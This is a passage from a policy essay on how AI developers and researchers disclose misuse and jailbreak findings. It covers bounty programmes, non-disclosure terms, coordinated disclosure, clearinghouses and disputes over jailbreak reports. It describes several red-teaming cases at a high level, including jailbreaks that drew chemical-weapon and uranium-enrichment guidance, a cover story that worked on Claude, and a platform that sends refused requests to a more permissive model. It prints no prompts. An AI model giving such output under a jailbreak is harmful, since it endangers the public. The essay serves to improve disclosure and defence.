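Two weeks before Anthropic published its report, security researchers were criticising a claim with much weaker evidence. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) said that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven product for measuring cyber risk.

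The researchers labelled certain ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups as an AI attack, without examining each one for signs of AI. This gave 2,272 out of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%. By this method, if a group once used a chatbot to write an email, all of its attacks would count as AI attacks.

The total of 2,811 is also questionable. It is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks listed for ten groups in a table elsewhere in the paper. The researchers counted eight of those groups as AI-enabled, and those eight carried out 2,272 of the attacks. The other two, Play and Medusa, carried out 539. The 80.83% therefore seems to be the eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks. Even if the eight groups had used AI every time, the percentage would not measure AI use in ransomware attacks in general.

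Critics focused on the paper's lack of evidence that AI was involved. Gooding (2025), writing for the software security company Socket, noted that the paper had no dataset and no definition of "AI-enabled", and that the CISA advisories it cited never mentioned AI. Beaumont, who called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", disputed its claim that the ransomware group REvil had used AI to set its ransom demands. He wrote that the claim appeared in none of the cited sources and that the group was active before the boom in generative AI. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, though both date from 2017.

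By then, the number had spread. In *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025), Sivesind told security professionals that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Michael Siegel, a co-author, said they were working on a new version. He described the main points as the growing use of AI in ransomware, the need to measure it and the steps companies could take to prepare. These claims are much more modest and don't depend on the 80% figure.

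The critics were right about the paper, but their own experience is limited evidence. Beaumont said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, but ransomware that a model helped to write may look like any other on a victim's computer, so an investigator could miss the AI's contribution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. One seller does not support the 80% figure, but the case shows why defenders need developers' reports as well as evidence from victims.

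### Whether developers now publish more

OpenAI was already reporting some of the missing kinds of detail before the argument over GTG-1002. In an October 2025 report, it matched attackers' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, according to The Stack, and described the simple programs that attackers had built with its models to control infected computers. Anthropic's later work suggests that it has also begun to give more of this detail.

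In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 banned accounts, based on its summaries of each account's activity. It concluded that the ability to coordinate AI agents now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. A study like this helps defenders understand common methods, but it doesn't replace the details of a particular attack.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report is 154 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO says the report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, which Easterly had asked for the year before.

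| Report | Technical detail |
|---|---|
| Volexity, October 2025 | Methods and indicators of compromise |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Behaviour matched to MITRE ATT&CK |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | A description of each phase, without indicators or the names of tools |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Snippets of code and prompts, and reportedly indicators |

The claim that Anthropic supplied indicators for every case comes from Maier's (2026) newsletter article, *AI in the Crosshairs*. It may be too generous, because Anthropic withheld even the countries involved in its biology cases. Still, the new report appears to give defenders considerably more information they can use. The timing is consistent with criticism having changed Anthropic's practice, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for publishing more.

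Anthropic was also more careful in attributing one of the attacks. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic described a group that spied on Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets as having methods consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence. From this wording, readers can see that the attribution rests on similar methods and can ask how similar they are.

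More detail has not settled whether Anthropic's reports can be trusted. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the media were again repeating Anthropic's unverifiable claims. This objection is strongest where Anthropic accuses its competitors. The company says operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through over 151 million exchanges. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, and the evidence is in its own records. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

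Readers also can't use the report to estimate how common misuse is, because Anthropic said it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026), Fable and Mythos models featured in only one case, in which someone used a larger model to train a smaller one. This is only mildly reassuring after the alarm over Fable 5 in June, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only a small part of the period the report covers, and a selection of notable cases can't rule out other misuse.

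### What to withhold and from whom

Developers have three main reasons to hold back details: protecting people's privacy, keeping investigations secret and not teaching attackers. These reasons don't apply equally to every kind of evidence.

Privacy matters most for the conversations themselves, which may contain a victim's stolen data or the work of someone who has done nothing wrong. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The application named civilian researchers and a military host laboratory. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't be certain of the research's ultimate purpose. Publishing the names of the scientists in its biology cases could have ruined their careers, and Anthropic withheld their identities because some may not have intended harm.

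Secrecy can help an investigation while the attackers don't know that anyone is watching. If they see their server's address in a public report, they will probably abandon it. But they also learn that something has gone wrong when the developer closes their accounts. The operator behind the chikungunya request returned with new identities within days of a ban. Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report about two months after detecting the campaign, so the group presumably already knew that Anthropic had found them. Secrecy might still have protected a government investigation, but Klein didn't give that reason in his reply to CyberScoop.

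Researchers have good reason to withhold the exact prompts that got past a safeguard, since other attackers could copy them. That reason hardly applies to indicators such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server, which help people recognise an attack but not carry one out. In the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic took roughly the opposite approach. It described the cover story that had worked on Claude, though not the exact wording, and kept the indicators private.

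Indicators also become less useful the longer developers wait to share them. The group that resembled Midnight Blizzard built a system that checked whether security software had detected its malware and rewrote the code until it escaped detection, so a fingerprint of one version may be useless against the next. Developers should therefore give indicators to likely targets immediately, including those without a sharing agreement, and publish them once secrecy no longer helps an investigation. Independent reviewers could examine the sensitive conversations in private and publish their conclusions about disputed points, such as how much of the GTG-1002 operation the model ran by itself.

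Reviewers with full access to one company's logs would still miss part of some operations. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a service that left Anthropic with no record of the conversations. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Investigators would also need the competitor's records to reconstruct what the platform's users obtained.

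## Rules and channels for disclosing a finding

AI companies set different rules about which outsiders may report a finding, what those people may publish and whether the company pays them.

### Coordinated disclosure

The usual procedure in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Suppose the flaw that Maria's model named in the logging software turned out to be new. She and the software's maintainers would go through five steps:

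1. Maria sends the maintainers a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. They acknowledge it, so she knows that somebody has read it.
3. They triage it, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is.
4. They write and test a fix while Maria keeps quiet. This period is called the embargo.
5. They release the fix, and both sides publish an account of the flaw so that users know to install the update.

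Coordinated disclosure came out of a long dispute between finders and vendors. In the 1990s, many finders believed that vendors ignored private reports because nobody else knew about the flaws. Some published everything at once, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. This put pressure on vendors, but attackers learned about the flaws before customers could protect themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe coordinated disclosure as a hard-won compromise. A vendor can't suppress a finding forever if it is reported through CERT/CC, which has taken reports since 1988. Disputes still happen sometimes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and they blame such episodes on vendors who make legal threats or break their promises.

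An embargo needs an end date, because otherwise a vendor can keep the finder quiet by never finishing the fix. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, though a patch or a compelling security reason can change the timing.

Anthropic keeps more control over the timing of disclosure when it receives a report. In the May 2026 policy for its security bounty, which covers its code and infrastructure, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and supports researchers' right to publish. But it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. The policy refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines but sets no deadline of its own for that confirmation.

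### Where jailbreaks strain the procedure

Coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that the vendor will eventually finish a repair, but with a jailbreak it is often unclear when that has happened. A developer can block one technique and still be exposed to similar ones, as with Amazon's report on Fable 5 and the UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.6. An embargo that lasts until the problem is completely gone may never end, so a fixed date makes more sense.

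Publishing a jailbreak also tends to do less good and more harm than publishing a software flaw. Thousands of companies learn from a notice about the logging software that they need to install an update. Chatbot users have nothing to install, and the jailbreak may be a piece of text that any reader can copy. The public mainly learns how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies respond.

When developers run their own models, an update reaches every user at once. This is an advantage over ordinary software, where attackers can read a security notice and target customers who haven't updated yet. Developers of open models lack this advantage because they can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

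Disclosure is most awkward when a technique works on many companies' models. Suppose a prompt works on models from four companies. If one company blocks it within a week and agrees to publication, anyone who reads the finder's account can still try the prompt on the other three companies' models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, someone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services should send a separate report to each organisation. This ensures that every company hears about the problem, but leaves the finder to negotiate a common publication date with all of them.

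### The channels compared

Programmes that pay researchers to find jailbreaks are recent. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was about to test an invitation-only one for universal jailbreaks.

The table below compares the main routes for reporting a jailbreak in 2026. Its information on Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and on the terms of Anthropic's cyber programme, comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who reported it in August.

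| Channel | Who may report | What they may publish | Who grades the report | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale | None |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | That the programme exists and that they take part; anything else needs permission | Anthropic, using an internal rubric | Up to $35,000 |
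| OpenAI, biology | Invited testers and accepted applicants | No findings, under the April 2026 terms | OpenAI, using an unpublished rubric | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; smaller awards at its discretion |
| Google | Any user, through feedback tools in its products | No agreed terms | Google | None |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | No agreed terms | SpaceXAI | None |
| Meta | No disclosure programme accepts jailbreaks | No agreed terms | Not applicable | None |

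Under one Anthropic programme, people who report a cyber jailbreak need no agreement with the company and are free to tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) are much stricter. Accepted participants need the company's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. They get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, and a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic pays them according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

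OpenAI's agreement is at least as broad. Under the April 2026 terms of its biology programme, it covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

OpenAI also runs a public safety bounty, but it excludes jailbreaks and directs researchers to its private campaigns for those. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, the public programme opened in March 2026 and accepts problems such as prompt injection by third parties and theft of data through AI agents. A researcher who tricks an OpenAI agent into leaking a stranger's files can therefore report it through the public programme, but has to apply to a private campaign to report a jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen.

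OpenAI's payment for a universal biology jailbreak is less than a third of the top payout in its bug bounty. In November 2026, OpenAI raised that top payout to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts reports of three of them in its vulnerability programme, but sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools in Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Another form is for unlawful content, and Google states on it that a report doesn't guarantee action. Neither tool lets the user describe the method that produced the answer, which a developer needs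 to know to block that method.

SpaceXAI excludes problems with its models from its bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. When Barton-Cooper wrote to that address, he got only an automated reply.

Outside companies can also attract jailbreakers with contests. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading developers. A contest can bring in people who would never fill in a disclosure form, but it doesn't help someone who finds a jailbreak on a subject the contest doesn't cover.

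### Non-disclosure agreements and the case for secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that the biology programmes' non-disclosure agreements have no end date. An embargo, by contrast, keeps the finder quiet for a few months at most and usually lets them warn other affected companies in the meantime. The biology agreements don't make clear whether a participant may tell another developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. The public also can't learn how many jailbreaks participants have found or how long the companies took to respond.

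Such terms may also put off good testers. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty and later founded Luta Security, asks why anyone would sign an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that most comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were critical. One commenter said the work was in their field but signing was a lot to ask. A few comments don't show how many qualified people stay away, but a biologist whose career depends on publications has an obvious reason to.

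Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty, but in the same policy it gives an email address where anyone can report them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far in claiming that someone who isn't accepted into one of these programmes, or won't sign, has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak about biological or chemical weapons. Their complaint is fair if it is about the terms, because the policy doesn't cover how Anthropic will grade these people's reports or when they may publish.

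Secrecy is much easier to justify when a model's output could help someone build a weapon. A terrorist could use a working prompt for such output within minutes of its publication, and nobody can take it back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can fix weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

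Some resolved jailbreaks are also worth keeping secret, because a prompt that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model, or on an open model that nobody can update. Even if it works nowhere, an attacker may learn from it how to design the next one. The questions Anthropic gives participants are sensitive too, because experts chose them to cover information that matters to someone making a biological weapon. A contract lets Anthropic enforce secrecy in a way that an informal promise would not.

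These reasons apply to prompts, outputs and technical details, but not to a statement that testers found three universal jailbreaks last year and the company took two weeks to block each one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep non-disclosure agreements for harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The agreements would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

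This seems like the right compromise, but someone would still have to decide what counts as "general terms". A sentence about how a jailbreak disguises its requests could be harmless background to one reader and a useful hint to another. The company should be able to check a draft for such hints, but it would need a deadline, or the review could become another way to prevent publication.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. By that reasoning, Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme is open to everyone but gives the people it most needs to attract little reason to use it.

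### Public rubrics and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to change how they grade reports. A developer should publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a finding qualifies as severe. Ideally, a researcher who disagrees with the grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the developer would include the decision in published statistics. Overruling experts often would damage the developer's reputation.

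They also want channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, including cyberattacks and weapons. Developers have partly done this. The two biology programmes now accept findings continuously, and anyone can read Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. But the biology rubrics are still private. Anthropic's biology programme is about biological threats, so a jailbreak that only produces instructions for a chemical weapon seems to fall outside it.

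Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers should also share jailbreak data and fixes with one another. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement to do this among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and publish how often they use it.

Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse, a single organisation that would handle jailbreak reports for all developers. It would work like this:

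1. A researcher passes an identity check and submits a jailbreak.
2. The clearinghouse grades it against a common rubric, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited embargo.
4. When the embargo ends, it helps the researcher publish and pays a bounty from money that the developers provide.

The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The clearinghouse would solve much of the problem with the prompt that works on four models, because all four companies would hear about it on the same day and work to the same deadline. The finder would no longer depend on the company with the most to lose from a high severity score.

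But an independent clearinghouse would bring new risks. It would hold a collection of working jailbreaks for the world's most capable models, which would be very attractive to spies and criminals. It would need permission to run each technique on every company's model, and a developer might refuse. Its income would come from the companies it grades, so they could threaten to stop paying if they disliked the results. It would still have to decide what researchers may publish if the embargo ends when one of the four companies has only partly fixed the problem. These difficulties are a reason to start with less dangerous jailbreaks and to guarantee the clearinghouse's funding for several years.

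### How FLARE-AI routes a report

Part of this system already exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Shayne Longpre and colleagues released in mid-2026 for writing one report and sending it to several organisations. It grew out of earlier proposals. In 2024, Longpre and others asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. In 2025, a larger group that included Longpre proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a wide scope, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected.

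Longpre and colleagues built the tool after AI researchers repeatedly asked them where to report flaws that affected several developers. The researchers often had to use several systems, each with its own form. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, only three let people report anonymously, while eight have some way of coordinating with other organisations.

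A person using FLARE-AI goes through eight steps. They start by answering questions that classify the problem, and their answers determine which other questions they see. The form has 17 to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.

FLARE-AI then generates a standard, machine-readable report. The reporter can download it and handle everything privately, in which case FLARE-AI doesn't store or send it. Otherwise, FLARE-AI can send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, reports can go directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, so a human coordinator can take over the negotiations.

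Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and tested early versions of the form with them between June and August 2025. Some watched demonstrations or answered written questions. Red teamers and security researchers used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. Nine of the 49 worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none worked for xAI.

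Sessions like these show where a form confuses people, and the team changed the design in response. The sessions can't show whether developers fix problems sooner when reports arrive this way. FLARE-AI can't make anyone act on a report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that its success depends on whether companies choose to take part. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, a reporter should choose recipients carefully. An incident database needs a record that the problem exists, but only the affected developers and a few expert testers need the full prompt.

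### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tries to get a weapons recipe from a model usually breaks the developer's usage policy, even if they intend to report the result. The developer could close their account or sue them. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, ban or prosecute people who test a system in good faith.

In its security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. But Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it doesn't promise to keep the researcher's account open. It also can't guarantee that prosecutors won't bring charges. Most importantly, the policy places jailbreaks outside the bounty's scope, so researchers who report one can't be sure the promise covers them. The rules also fit jailbreaks badly, because testers must not exploit a vulnerability more than is needed to prove it exists,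 and a convincing jailbreak report may require hundreds of attempts.

A company can protect research without paying for it. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI excluded reports about its models' behaviour from the bounty and directed people to a feedback form instead. Its safe harbour still covered research on those problems if people followed the policy. Developers that don't want to run a jailbreak bounty could easily do the same.

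In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research, which gives testers some protection. The policy's definition of such research refers to testing for security flaws, so whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability could have legal consequences. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. It also doesn't give testers a legal right, and the department can withdraw it.

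Advance permission is the clearest protection for researchers. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme get a copy of the model for authorised testing, so they have little reason to fear a ban for asking the programme's harmful questions. In return, they give up most of their freedom to publish. Independent testers keep that freedom but are less certain how the company will treat them. An open channel combined with an explicit safe harbour for jailbreak research would spare researchers the choice between protection and freedom to publish.

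### When governments hear about a finding

Amazon's finding reached the US government through a phone call between its chief executive and White House officials. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic committed to a more regular process. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate and notify the appropriate officials. It will also let the government test the safeguards it builds in response, and share its misuse reports with officials before publishing them.

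Anthropic will also take part in a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which President Trump established in an executive order on 2 June. It is separate from the independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

The commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic doesn't set a deadline for notifying anyone or define "significant". It classified Amazon's finding as minor, so it might not have reported the jailbreak that caused the crisis. Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by tying notification to its own severity scale, for example by promising to report anything rated CJS-2 or above within a day. However, it would still assign the rating, and a participant in its biology programme who disagreed would need its permission to tell officials about the jailbreak.

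Ben Hayum's proposal for CNAS would give the government its own source of information. CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in and test reports themselves, share the results across the government and authorise any public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Depending on severity, the government's response could range from having the developer block the jailbreak to restricting the model to verified users or cutting off public access. If a jailbreak had already spread, officials could help likely targets strengthen their systems.

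With such a process, a lone researcher could reach the same officials as Amazon's chief executive. It would also give the government an alternative to relying on the reporter's reputation or the developer's reassurance. The rule on disclosure is more troubling because Hayum doesn't explain what would happen to a researcher who published without authorisation, or how long officials could withhold it. The National Security Agency also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so some researchers may hesitate to give it working attack methods. An embargo with a fixed time limit would make the proposal easier for them to accept.

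Neither arrangement requires every developer to report. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, argues that reporting serious incidents should be mandatory because governments know much less than companies about the technology's risks, and companies may be reluctant to disclose what went wrong. Longpre and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act is beginning to require incident reports, but they define an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Under a law that covered only harmful events, officials would learn about an attack carried out with a jailbroken model, but probably not about a jailbreak that a researcher found before anyone had used it.

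## What happens when a finding is disputed

A developer may reject a report or not reply, even when the researcher sends it through the right channel. The researcher's next step depends on what the developer disputes.

| Developer's position | Example | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't happen as described | DeepSeek concluded that its model had made up the secrets it seemed to leak | Repeating the test and comparing the output with the real secrets |
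| It happened but isn't a vulnerability | Microsoft closed John Russell's Copilot reports | An agreed rule about what counts |
| It is a weakness but a minor one | Anthropic put the Amazon finding in its mildest category | Comparing the output with what other models and tools provide |
| None, because nobody replied | xAI sent only an automated response to a jailbreak report | A deadline after which the finder may go elsewhere |

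A single reply can combine several positions. When Anthropic answered Pliny, it denied that Fable 5 had written some of the outputs and argued that the rest contained nothing dangerous. Pliny could have answered the denial with a complete recording of the session, but that wouldn't have shown that the information was dangerous.

### Silence, delay and contested severity

Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated response.

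This is one side's account, and the article includes no comment from the company, now called SpaceXAI. Someone there may have read the email and blocked the technique without telling him. But a finder who gets no reply can't know that, so he can't judge whether it is safe to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps some companies quiet. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but they give no evidence that it applies to xAI, and a neglected inbox could also explain the company's silence.

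Developers usually answer well-connected organisations, but they may still dispute the finding. Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and he has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers still contest the severity of FAR.AI's findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave and Barton-Cooper don't describe a particular case, so readers can't tell who was right about severity. A developer may know of another safeguard that would have stopped the attack, or it may just dislike the result. The complaint about timing is stronger, because a finder needs a date for the update even when both sides agree on how serious the problem is.

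A company can also declare a problem solved when the finder thinks it isn't. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December that draws on an IEEE Spectrum article, describes one such dispute. A researcher working with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon's CERT found seven ways to jailbreak language models, which gave recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the seven worked on Claude. He reported them, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut in November, he retried one, which he calls Inception. He says that exactly the same prompts worked and that Anthropic didn't answer his messages.

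If he is right, Anthropic may never have blocked the prompts, or it may have blocked them on one model and then released another on which they work. The severity is also uncertain, since anyone can find a recipe for a petrol bomb, while advice on enriching uranium could matter more. Marking the report as resolved is a problem in any case, because a company then has little reason to look at it again. Anthropic had announced in June that it was creating a team to monitor its key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. That makes his unanswered messages harder to explain, unless he sent them to an address outside those channels.

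Anthropic allows much less time when it is the one reporting a flaw. If the maintainers of a piece of software don't answer its first report, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that this wait will fall to 15 days for reports sent from January 2027. Anthropic is also giving maintainers 30 more days to deal with serious flaws that have already passed its old 90-day deadline, and will then publish them.

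Independent researchers could adopt the timetable for escalation, but not the practice of publishing full details, which would be reckless for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions. Under the 15-day rule, Barton-Cooper would have taken his report to a coordinator by mid-November 2025.

Some recent disputes concern conventional flaws. In November, Lyons reported in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* that a browser extension able to control Dispatch, part of Anthropic's Claude products, could make the Claude desktop program run code, even on a different machine signed into the same account. Lyons wrote that Anthropic had known about the flaw since May and done nothing to fix it. Anthropic could argue that someone who installs a hostile extension has already taken a serious risk, but it couldn't argue that the attack affects only the attacker's own session, because the code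 runs on the victim's computer.

### Where a finder can turn next

A finder who can't persuade the developer can publish. When Russell went public about Copilot, the press covered it, specialists argued over it, and Microsoft gave an explanation but stood by its decision. Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI privately and got less of a response. A company has more reason to answer a finding that its customers can see, which may be partly why many jailbreakers post theirs on X.

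Russell could publish fairly safely because he hadn't shown that his techniques could hurt anybody else. Barton-Cooper couldn't have posted his prompt without offering chemical weapon instructions to everyone who read it. He described the episode about ten months after his email but left out the method. The public learned how xAI had behaved but couldn't test the claim.

Journalists can also get a company's attention without printing the method. Mediafax's *AI-ul chinezesc care a stârnit îngrijorare*, a Romanian article, relays a Fox News report on tests by the researcher Peter Garrigan. He said that people could manipulate Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, into giving information about biological weapons, the nerve gas sarin and assassinations. Moonshot opened an internal investigation and contacted him, though it had not publicly confirmed all his results. Garrigan added that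 American models have similar problems, a qualification that the headline omits.

Headlines can also blame the wrong company. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) covered flaws that the security firm Alt Security had found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants work with other computer systems. The researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon's cloud business and reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. Someone who read only the headline could easily think that Anthropic had to supply all the fixes.

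According to Alt Security, developers had released fixes for the five flaws it had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. This could mean that publicity makes companies work faster, or just that the firm waited for fixes before it published, as finders normally do.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can approach many companies at once and carries more authority than a stranger would. After CERT/CC's 2025 note about two jailbreaks, various vendors changed their services, but six large companies sent it no statement. In the Inception dispute, the researcher's work with CERT colleagues may have helped him get a response, but by his own account it didn't get him a lasting fix. A coordinator can't make a company act, and involving one means that more people have a copy of the jailbreak.

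The finder could instead warn rival developers whose models have the same weakness. This can protect the rivals' users even if the first company does nothing. If a rival reproduces the finding and fixes the weakness, the first company will find it harder to claim there was nothing to fix. CERT/CC's note is the nearest public example, although in that case a neutral body dealt with the companies. A finder who does this alone might break a non-disclosure agreement, and a rival might be more interested in embarrassing a competitor than in the weakness.

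Amazon's case shows how quickly a company can respond when someone takes a finding to a government. Andy Jassy spoke to the Treasury Secretary on a Thursday, and Anthropic had taken both models offline by Friday night. Within three weeks, it had also trained a new classifier, outlined a severity scale and announced a public reporting programme. No other finder in these cases achieved nearly as much. Jassy called only two days after Fable 5 came out, so Amazon hadn't spent months waiting for a reply.

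But Amazon had no control over what the government did with the information. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls. An Amazon engineer told them that some colleagues joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" for the whole industry. A finder who only wants one technique blocked has reason to think carefully before taking this route, and most finders couldn't reach a Treasury Secretary anyway.

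### The open letter on Fable 5

The government's order drew much of the security profession into the dispute. On Sunday 14 June 2026, two days after the order, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, called *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*.

The number of signatories grew quickly. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 on Sunday evening, and Kahn put the number at about 100 on Monday. SC Media then counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories included Katie Moussouris, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and senior staff from Google, Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom.

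The signatories made four main claims:

- Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good".
- The jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which the government should not treat as an offensive capability.
- GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7 can do similar work.
- Taking the models away hurts defenders, while Chinese open models are only months behind the best American ones.

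They asked the government to lift the controls. They also wanted it to base future AI rules on scientific evidence and a democratic process, to enforce them fairly and openly, and to restrict models only as far as public safety requires.

The claim about other models has held up best. Anthropic's comparison of the models, published two weeks later, supported it with a result that people could check. The support isn't fully independent, because Anthropic had already made a similar argument about GPT-5.5 before the signatories wrote their letter.

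The claim that the models are "not uniquely good" goes too far. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Stamos also told Axios that only Mythos 5 and its earlier preview version could turn proofs of concept (demonstrations that a flaw can be exploited) into fully autonomous attacks. His narrower argument, that Amazon hadn't unlocked this ability in Fable 5, was better. He said nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find all the security bugs, and Amazon wasn't claiming that anyone could.

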